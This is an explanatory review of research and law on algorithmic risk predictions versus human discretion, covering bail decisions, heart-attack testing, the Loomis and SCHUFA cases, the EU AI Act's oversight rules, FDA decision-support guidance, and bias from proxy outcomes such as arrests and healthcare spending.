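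Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses "crime" as shorthand for failing to return, so its best-known result, that an algorithm could cut crime by about a quarter, refers to missed court dates.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. This doesn't prove that the judges misread the risk, because they might have known it and thought detention so harmful that a 56% risk didn't justify it.

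Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones. The most lenient fifth of judges released about 83 of every 100 defendants, and the next fifth released about 76. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so the two groups saw similar defendants. The researchers could take the lenient judges' 83, remove the seven with the highest predicted risk, and compare how many of the remaining 76 missed court with how many of the stricter judges' 76 did. They knew the outcomes for the remaining 76 because the lenient judges had released them all.

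Only a third of the stricter judges' extra detentions came from the 12% of people with the highest predicted risk. If these judges had differed from the others only in having a lower threshold for detention, all of the extra detentions would have come from that group.

The researchers trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, using no information about who missed court. A judge has all the facts this model has, and can also see the defendant's manner and hear the lawyers. If she uses that extra information well, she should do better than a model of her own decisions. The table compares ways of choosing whom to detain, starting from the lenient judges' decisions.

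| Who or what picks the extra detentions | Fall in missed court dates if detention rises by 6.6 points | Rise in detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The second most lenient fifth of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The model of missed court dates | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Models that the researchers trained on one judge's cases at a time also did better than the real judges, even though, unlike a model of judges in general, they could not benefit from averaging out individual judges' quirks. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever moves judges away from their own usual practice, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, is mostly noise. This result bears more directly on discretion than any other in the paper, because the model lacks only what the judge adds to her usual practice on the day.

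### The simulated gains

Replacing all the judges' decisions would mean releasing some people they had detained, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved by assuming they were like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, detaining people in order of predicted risk would cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut the detention rate from 26.4% to 15.4% with no more missed court dates.

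The assumption fails if judges can see danger that the records don't show. In the paper's example, judges never release young men with a certain gang tattoo, and the records don't mention tattoos. The young men who were released would then make the detained ones look safer than they are. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested the most pessimistic case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would certainly have missed court. The estimated fall in missed court dates shrank to about 14%, which is 58% of the original estimate, and the fall in jailing shrank to about 19%, which is 44% of the original. Gains remain because most come from detaining risky people whom judges released, and those people's outcomes are known.

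The result seems to hold outside New York. In records of 151,461 people facing felony charges in 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009, the same method would have cut missed court dates and new arrests by 18.8% without increasing detentions, or cut detentions by 24.5% without increasing missed court dates or new arrests. The result also does not depend much on sophisticated software. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, also beat the New York judges, and the newer model's gain was only 25% larger.

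All these figures come from comparing judges with a rule that everyone obeys. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they don't intend the algorithm to replace judges' decisions, and that only a trial could show the effect of giving it to judges. Judges' overrides might make the results better or worse than the rule's. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in the courts it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

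Another difficulty is that some of the released defendants had paid bail, which gave them a reason to return to court. When the simulation releases someone whom a judge kept in jail, it assumes that the court could find a bail amount he can afford that works equally well.

### Aims the data leave out

The main objection to these comparisons is that judges may properly care about things the measured outcome leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. Suppose a judge releases a mother with a 50% risk of missing court because nobody else can look after her baby, and detains a man with a 40% risk who has no dependants. A researcher who counts only missed court dates will score this as a mistake, even if the judge knew both risks exactly.

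The most obvious omitted aim is public safety. In the simulation, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court reduced arrests for violent crimes by 15%, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The people most likely to miss court were also more likely than average to be arrested for almost anything. If New York judges had been detaining people they thought violent, whatever the law said, the ranking would have led to more violence. As far as crime goes, this answers the objection well, because the rule did better on each kind of crime the researchers checked, so the result doesn't depend on how a judge weighs one kind against another.

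Racial fairness is another candidate. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of the defendants judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would have jailed. When the researchers capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants the algorithm could detain at the judges' own figures, almost all of the gain remained. A court could therefore have that gain without a larger racial disparity than judges produce, though that is a low standard. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap between New York's release rates for white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the release decisions themselves.

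Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs and families, so they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. It gave bail guidelines, which drew on statistical predictions, to eight of 16 judges chosen at random. Those eight judges' decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other eight's did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims correctly would have ignored the guidelines. But a judge might also follow a guideline because it is official policy, or because judges are less likely to be blamed for a mistake that others would also have made. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the judges had good reasons for their earlier decisions.

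That gap matters for the model of judges' decisions too. If a judge departs from her usual practice because a defendant is about to start a job, her decision may lead to more missed court dates and still be right. The simulated cut in jailing has a similar weakness, because it counts every detention as equally bad, whether the person detained is the mother or the man with no dependants.

*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) objects more broadly that studies such as this one reduce a case to a single prediction target and so hide how decisions build up from one hearing to the next. For instance, detention can make a conviction more likely, which a count of missed court dates would not show.

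Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives the judge a narrow task. They warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where a judge also has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even if a tool predicted reoffending better than a sentencing judge, her sentences would not necessarily be wrong.

### A test that allows for different aims

Rambachan (2022) starts from the objection in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. He points out that Kleinberg and colleagues compare the algorithm with all the judges together, which requires assuming that judges have the same aims and are equally well informed. He instead tests each judge separately to see whether any threshold, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain her decisions.

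The test relies on the threshold rule, under which a judge should release everyone whose risk of missing court is below her threshold and detain everyone whose risk is above it. Wherever she sets the threshold, the people she releases from any one group should therefore miss court no more often than the people she detains from any other group would have. This holds even if she has information about them that isn't in the records, since better information would only help her sort them. If the people she releases from one group miss court 50% of the time, while those she detains from another would have missed it at most 40% of the time, her decisions are not consistent with any threshold.

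Rambachan can set an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court, because other judges released similar people. For example, lenient judges release 90 of 100 defendants with similar predicted risks, and 18 miss court. The ten they detain might all have missed court too, so the most that could miss court is 28 in 100. A stricter judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 60 defendants, of whom 12 miss court. That leaves at most 16 (28 minus 12) of the 40 she detained, or 40%, who would have missed court.

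He applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least 20% of them, or five judges, failed. The paper's summary refers to "at least 20% of judges in New York City", but the test covered only 25 of the 265 judges in the data. The figure is also a minimum, because a judge passes if the evidence against her isn't strong enough. The other 20 judges may have made mistakes that the test could not detect.

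The result depends on Rambachan's assumption that only certain characteristics can affect how bad a detention or a missed court date is, and that everything else matters only as evidence of risk. He shows that the test is impossible without some such limit, because a judge might have a different threshold for every combination of characteristics, and then any decision could be reasonable.

| What may change a judge's threshold | Share of the 25 judges who fail |
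|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

A judge could therefore have a much higher threshold for older defendants than for younger ones, for good reasons or bad, and Rambachan would not count that as a prediction mistake. This improves on assuming that every judge has the same aims, but it still doesn't cover the mother and her baby, because childcare isn't among the characteristics that may change the threshold. A judge who often released high-risk parents for their children's sake could fail the test even if every prediction was correct.

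The pattern of the failures makes family circumstances a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule them out. The judges who failed treated defendants at the top and bottom of the risk range as more alike than they were. Family circumstances would produce the same pattern only if they happened to favour high-risk defendants over low-risk ones.

### Testing for heart attacks

Omitted payoffs are less of a problem in an emergency department, where the measured outcome, the patient's health, is most of what the doctor is trying to protect. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and examined cases where the doctor's decision did not match the predicted risk.

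The study found both over-testing and under-testing. Doctors tested some patients despite a low predicted risk, and these tests seldom led to anything that helped the patients. Doctors did not test some other patients who had a high predicted risk, and some of these went on to have serious heart problems or die.

A doctor might have had good reasons for not testing a high-risk patient, who might have been too frail for treatment or refused the test. To account for this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared hospital shifts that test patients at different rates. Suppose one shift tests 10% of patients and another tests 5%, but similar people arrive during both. Frailty and refusals should be equally common on the two shifts, so they can't explain a difference in how patients fare. If high-risk patients do better on the first shift and low-risk patients do no better, the extra tests were worth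 doing only for those at high risk. The comparison confirmed that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

Doctors' values and pay don't easily explain why they test low-risk patients while failing to test high-risk ones. Doctors who fear lawsuits, or whose hospitals earn money from each test, will set a low risk threshold for testing and test too many people, while those who worry about the harm of invasive tests will set a high threshold and test too few. But in either case, they have no reason to test a low-risk patient and skip a high-risk one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors misjudge the risk itself. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of it and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

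The right remedy depends on the cause. A health system that thought the cause was money might pay less for each test. Doctors would then do fewer tests, but if they still ranked patients' risk badly, they would drop some tests that high-risk patients needed.

### How many decisions to hand over

Evidence that people make mistakes leaves open how much of their work a machine should do. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two options to features of a car. The first, like a lane-departure warning, would alert a judge only when she was about to release someone at very high risk. If judges followed every warning, raising the detention rate by one percentage point would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%. The second, like an autopilot, would recommend a decision in every case and let the judge override it.

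Rambachan simulated replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's. He measured the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, assuming the worst case wherever an outcome was missing. For the judges who had failed his test, he first automated only the highest-risk and lowest-risk cases, where they had made their mistakes. Whatever weights he chose, the results were at least as good as the judges' own, and up to 20% better.

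When he automated all of those judges' decisions, whether the results improved depended on the relative weights given to missed court dates and detentions. With some weights, the results were up to 25% worse than the judges' own. This may be partly because judges know something useful about medium-risk defendants, and partly because the worst-case method counts heavily against any rule that releases people whom no judge has released before. A court could therefore automate the clearest cases without first agreeing on how many missed court dates justify a detention, but it would have to agree on that before automating the rest.

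## The case for keeping a person in charge, and what the law requires

Studies that compare people with formulas count outcomes, such as missed court dates or undiagnosed heart attacks. One argument for keeping a person in charge is that people sometimes know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, which could improve those outcomes. Other arguments concern how a court or hospital reaches its decision, and they could hold even if the formula made fewer mistakes. The arguments should be tested separately, because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

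### Rare facts that settle a case

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review favoured formulas, also gave the best-known reason for departing from one. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with 90%. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but this one settles the question. Similarly, a judge may learn that a defendant missed his last two hearings because he was in hospital.

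Real broken legs are hard to tell from imagined ones. Suppose a tool predicts correctly in 80% of ordinary cases. Overriding it because of a real broken leg replaces a wrong prediction with a right one. Overriding it in an ordinary case spoils a right prediction 80% of the time and corrects a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average loss of 0.6 correct predictions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than 37.5% of them involve a real broken leg. For a tool that is right in 95% of ordinary cases, the threshold is about 47%.

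Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't cover. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted that figure with approval in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), but it didn't show how many of the disagreements are justified, and this argument for human discretion depends entirely on that. The argument fails in courts where most overrides make predictions worse, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found for most of the bail judges they studied, even if judges there occasionally catch an important fact the tool missed.

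### Treating the defendant as an individual

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that the judge had sentenced him using data about a group.

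Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, says in its guide that the tool predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. According to the corrections department, a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. An expert witness for Loomis compared this to how insurers group drivers.

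But any prediction about a person draws on what other people have done. A judge who thinks that young men with long records usually reoffend is also generalising, from the cases she happens to remember. So the objection can't be that only formulas generalise.

Two narrower versions of the argument hold up better. The first is that a defendant is entitled to have somebody listen to the facts of his own case, even if they rarely change the result. That makes the broken-leg case a matter of rights, so a low rate of useful overrides wouldn't refute it. The second is that a sentence is partly punishment for what the offender did, and the reoffending rate of people like him has no bearing on what he deserves for it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this point, calling a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence. The point has less force at a bail hearing, where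 the court isn't punishing anyone and the main question is what the defendant will do next.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes sex into account. The two sides couldn't agree on how it does so, because the method is secret. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said that the tool only compared each man with other men. The court held that using sex made the predictions more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex.

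Accuracy doesn't always settle such questions in American law. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, although the state had statistics to support the difference. The Court based its decision on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which Loomis didn't invoke.

### Reasons that someone can contest

A defendant who knows why a court ruled against him can try to show that the reasons are wrong. Loomis could do this only in part. His COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes in them. He couldn't find out how the tool weighed the answers, because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret.

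The court decided that this was enough. It distinguished Loomis's case from earlier ones in which judges had relied on reports that the defendant never saw, including a Florida case that ended in a death sentence. Loomis had the same report as his judge and could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

Because the PSA's points are public, a defendant can show how an error affected his score. In the earlier example, a man of 30 missed one court date last year. If that record is a clerical error, his lawyer can show that he should have two points instead of four for missing court, and four instead of five for a new arrest. With COMPAS, the lawyer could correct the same error but couldn't show whether it had affected his score.

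How far a defendant can contest a decision therefore depends on the tool as well as on whether a person decides. A defendant can appeal against a judge's written reasons, but nobody can check whether those were her actual reasons, whereas a published points system has no unstated reasons. The defendant needs someone with the power to hear his challenge and change the result, and that person could review the decision after it has been made automatically. So this argument supports a right of appeal more clearly than it supports having a person make every initial decision.

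### Someone who answers for the result

Keeping a person in charge gives the defendant or patient someone to hold responsible. A judge can be asked to explain a decision and a medical board can discipline a doctor, but neither is possible with a formula. Holding the person responsible is fair only if they could have prevented or corrected the mistake.

Generative AI makes the problem more serious. Two new tools draft reports on chest X-rays for radiologists to check, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has given both a "breakthrough" designation. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but isn't approval, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. It is reasonable to hold a radiologist responsible for signing a draft that contradicts the scan in front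 of her, but she has no way of knowing how often the model misses a collapsed lung across thousands of patients.

American healthcare provider groups are making a similar case to the FDA. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in moving the responsibility elsewhere. Still, the maker could be responsible for the accuracy of the prediction, and the clinician for her judgement about what to do with it. That division would be harder with a tool that gives only a recommendation, since a bad recommendation may come from a wrong prediction or from a threshold that doesn't suit the patient.

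### Whose values count in a treatment decision

Suppose two patients have had surgery for the same cancer, and an AI correctly estimates that each has a 12% chance of recurrence. Chemotherapy would cut that risk to 9%, but it leaves 30% of patients with permanently numb fingers. For every 100 patients like these, it prevents three recurrences and causes 30 cases of numbness. The treatment is worth having only for a patient who thinks a recurrence is more than ten times as bad as numb fingers.

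One patient is a retired teacher who wants to live as long as possible. The other is a watchmaker who needs his hands to earn a living and would rather take a somewhat higher risk than lose his work.

| | Teacher | Watchmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of recurrence without chemotherapy | 12% | 12% |
| How bad a recurrence is, compared with numb fingers | 20 times | 5 times |
| Threshold for chemotherapy | 6% | 24% |
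| Better choice | Chemotherapy | No chemotherapy |

Neither patient is making a mistake. Suppose their doctor thinks a recurrence is 15 times as bad as numbness. Her threshold is 8%, so if she decides for them, both get chemotherapy, which is wrong for the watchmaker. A hospital protocol with an 8% threshold would lead to the same result. Keeping a person in charge doesn't help the watchmaker if that person is the doctor, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't help him either.

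The argument from values therefore supports putting the patient in charge, with the doctor's help. The doctor may know things that bear on his choice, such as how well people with numb fingers adapt after a year, but that is a prediction, and a machine might be better at it. The patient should judge how much losing his work would matter to him. The argument is weaker when the patient is unconscious, or when his choice affects other people, as with an infectious disease.

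Courts have no close equivalent to patients' autonomy. Nearly every defendant would choose to be released, and the judge has to weigh the defendant's liberty against harm to others. Whether the judge, the legislature or a local committee should set the threshold for release is a political question, and an argument about patients' autonomy can't settle it.

### What *Loomis* allows

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS at sentencing.

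| A judge may use the score to help | A judge may not use the score to |
|---|---|
| Divert low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative | Determine whether someone goes to prison |
| Assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community | Settle that question, as the "determinative factor" |
| Set the terms of probation and supervision, and responses to violations | Determine how severe the sentence is |

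The first row is hard to apply because, if a low score can keep one offender out of prison, another may be sent there for not having one. Judges could perhaps treat the score only as a reason for leniency, but Loomis's judge cited it as a reason against probation, and the court let the sentence stand.

A judge who considers COMPAS must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court required every background report containing the scores to list the limits on their use, along with five warnings:

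- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
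- The developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The evidence behind these warnings was mixed. A New York study had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 follow-up found that its general scale, but not its violence scale, met the usual standard. In Florida, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk much more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this. The court said it was in no position to evaluate the research.

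The warnings give a judge reasons to be cautious about a score but don't specify how much to adjust it. If she reads that a score may overstate the risk for a Black defendant, she still doesn't know whether to treat a 60% risk as 55% or 30%. Two judges who take the same warning seriously could place the same defendant on opposite sides of a threshold.

"Determinative" is also a difficult word. A score affects people only if it sometimes changes a decision, and when it does, it has made the difference between prison and probation. The rule makes sense only if it means that no score, however high, can be enough by itself. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify this in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to also assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court had refused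 Northpointe's request to file a brief, and that the justices had then asked repeatedly how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

Loomis lost largely because his judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may be true, but the judge had already seen the score when sentencing him. A court can't test such a claim for one defendant, though it can test it across many cases by withholding the score at random, as the Dane County experiment did.

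### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

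A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each result. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and broadly how it was calculated but, like Northpointe, kept the weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

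The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role". It had also pointed out a gap in protection if the bank alone was treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

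Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, notes that the result depends on this factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision when one lender uses it and as information when another does. How often a lender overrides the score becomes relevant to the legal question, although it is an imperfect measure of the score's influence. Suppose a loan officer refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. She may be following the score, or she may have read each file and reached the same conclusion independently, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show which.

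In *Loomis*, the American court accepted one judge's account of what he would have done without the score, while in *SCHUFA* the European court used a pattern across many cases, which is harder to fabricate afterwards.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could extend to medicine. If a hospital's staff almost always refused a treatment to patients whom a tool scored below some level, a patient could argue that the score was the decision, even though a person signed the form. That argument would not automatically succeed, because *SCHUFA* was about credit. When criminal courts and police handle data about offences, they mostly fall under a separate EU directive instead of the GDPR.

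### Designing tools for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion too much weight. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

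These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some tools that help courts apply the law. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, which included many medical devices under the 2024 Act.

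Article 14 goes further than *Loomis* because it requires developers to make effective oversight possible, whereas *Loomis* leaves judges to work with whatever the tool provides. But because the duty is only to make oversight possible, a system could comply even if the people overseeing it rarely noticed mistakes, as can happen on a busy ward.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a tool's suggestion helps determine whether the FDA regulates the tool as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device only if it meets all four of the Act's conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

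| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Uses a radiologist's written findings | Reads the scan itself |
| It works from medical information | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses continuous glucose readings |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Lists treatment options for a doctor | Gives recommendations to a patient |
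| The professional can independently review the basis of its suggestions | Explains its inputs, method and evidence | Supports an urgent decision that leaves no time for review |

The fourth condition is the closest American medicine comes to a legal definition of keeping a person in charge. The professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation so that she doesn't rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients their data came from. The software should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. These recommendations apply to proprietary software too. Developers need only summarise the method, so a doctor might learn more than Loomis could about where a score came from but still not know the weights.

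Urgency matters because review takes time. A tool that uses routine facts such as blood pressure and smoking to predict a patient's future risk of heart disease can fall outside regulation as a device, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has to act quickly. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without saying when a decision becomes time-critical. A developer whose tool predicts risk over the next week therefore can't be sure whether it will be regulated as a device.

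Software that fails any of the conditions counts as a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. For software that meets them all, the law effectively lets a doctor's review replace the agency's. That is reasonable if doctors do review the suggestions and notice bad ones. But the conditions concern what the software is intended for and what it explains, so a tool can meet them even if most doctors click "accept" without reading further.

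The conditions also fit poorly with patients' values. Software that lists options for the watchmaker's doctor may not be regulated as a device, but the same software would be if it gave recommendations directly to the watchmaker. This is reasonable because he is less able to spot a medical error, but he knows best how much his hands matter to him. The guidance does allow software for doctors to consider patients' preferences. One of its examples is a tool that takes them into account when it drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment.

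Generative AI may lead to different rules. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA suggested matching its scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and degree of autonomy. The paper isn't even draft guidance (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), so the January test still applies.

### Can people do what the rules ask of them?

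Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore make bad tools easier to adopt, because an agency can answer critics of an inaccurate or biased tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. The same defence helps the agency avoid blame for any harm the tool causes.

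*Loomis* fits this description fairly well. The court had heard serious doubts about the tool's accuracy and its treatment of minorities, and it responded by passing those doubts on to sentencing judges. The same criticism partly applies to the FDA's approach, because a tool can avoid the agency's scrutiny if someone is expected to review its output, even though that review may never happen. Excluding urgent decisions from this exemption partly answers the criticism, since it removes some of the cases where review is least likely to work.

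Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone, so the objection that removing the judge leaves the flawed tool in place doesn't count against his proposal.

A better reply is that people can be poor at finding errors unprompted and still be good at dealing with a specific complaint. A judge who looks through hundreds of scores for mistakes has little to go on. If a lawyer tells her that a missed court date attributed to one defendant belongs to another man with the same name, she only has to check a record. The defendant has a strong reason to look for errors, and the judge has the power to correct them. Green's objection therefore need not defeat the right to contest a decision, provided that the defendant can see enough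 of the tool to know what to challenge. The objection also doesn't apply to the watchmaker's choice, because he isn't checking the AI's prediction when he turns down chemotherapy.

The reply doesn't justify routine sign-off, where a clinician or judge approves each result and the law treats that approval as a safeguard. Whether the safeguard works is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a radiology department and a bail court. The FDA already says that some developers may need usability testing to show that professionals can review their software's suggestions. A stricter rule could require hospitals to put known errors into simulated cases and count how many their clinicians catch.

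## The case that a prediction already contains judgements

Critics of the division between prediction and judgement argue that values enter a decision when developers choose what a tool will predict and which records to use as a measure of it. The division places values much later, when someone sets a threshold. If the critics are right, a doctor or judge who receives a seemingly neutral estimate is relying on judgements that somebody else has already made.

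### From design to display

The Public Safety Assessment is a good example because its scoring is public and can be followed from start to finish. Its developers first had to choose which outcomes to predict. They chose three things that may go wrong if a court releases a defendant, but left out the harms that detention may cause, such as the loss of a job.

The developers then need data on each outcome. Courts record missed hearings, but nobody records every crime, so the developers use arrests as a proxy. They also chose the inputs. Being 22 or younger adds two points to the new-arrest score, as many as a previous sentence to incarceration. Youth may well predict arrest, but whether it should count against a defendant is also a moral question. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) studied a risk tool in Broward County, Florida, and found that data on defendants' neighbourhoods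 barely improved its predictions but substantially widened the gaps in scores between races and between richer and poorer defendants. Deciding whether to use such data means judging whether the small gain in accuracy justifies the wider gaps.

A prediction also depends on the population used to make it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that violent reoffending in some places that use the PSA is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it. Suppose 10% of flagged defendants in the original data were later arrested for a violent offence, but only 1% are in a county with less violent crime. A judge there who would detain anyone with a risk above 5%, and who takes the flag to mean 10%, will detain people she would release if she knew the local figure. This is mostly a factual error, which local data could correct. Using the tool before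 collecting those data is a value choice, because defendants bear the harm of any mistakes in the meantime.

Bands hide some of what the tool has calculated, since a man with three points for violence gets the same "no" as a man with none. How the results are displayed matters too. Calaveras and Tuolumne counties print success rates beside the scores, so a judge reads that 68% of people like this defendant had no new arrest. She might have reacted differently to the equivalent statement that 32% were arrested again.

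The cut-off for action is set last, in the local grid, and is the only one of these choices that looks like judgement in the economists' sense. Agrawal and colleagues could accept all of this and reply that people made the earlier judgements too. But developers made them long before the case arose, and the judge can't undo them by moving the cut-off. She can change how high the risk of arrest must be before she detains someone, but not the developers' choice of arrest as the outcome to predict.

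### Arrest in place of crime

Suppose 100 people are released from jail into each of two neighbourhoods, and 40 in each group commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 20 of the 40. In the second, they arrest 10. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will put the risk at 20% for the first group and 10% for the second. A judge who detains anyone whose predicted risk is above 15% would detain everyone from the first neighbourhood and nobody from the second, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. More data and better software would only make the predictions match the pattern of arrests more closely.

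Police miss a great deal of crime. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch some groups more often than others, studies of a tool's fairness may also be misleading, since they check its predictions against the same kind of record. Wang and colleagues expect the error to disadvantage Black people because of over-policing.

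How much this matters depends on the outcome being predicted. The objection doesn't apply to missed court dates, so it doesn't affect the main result of the New York bail study. But that study's evidence that the algorithm would also have reduced violence came from arrests. Arrests for violent crimes are probably a better guide to crime than arrests for theft, because police solve a larger share of violent crimes, though still less than half.

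### Spending in place of medical need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. These algorithms cover roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

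The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, excluding race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

By a common standard, the score was fair in predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the score was badly skewed as a guide to illness. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same scores.

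The reason is that the health system spent $1,801 less a year per Black patient than per white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, including transport, work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and mistrust of medicine. Because of this spending gap, a model that predicts cost accurately has to understate Black patients' needs. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

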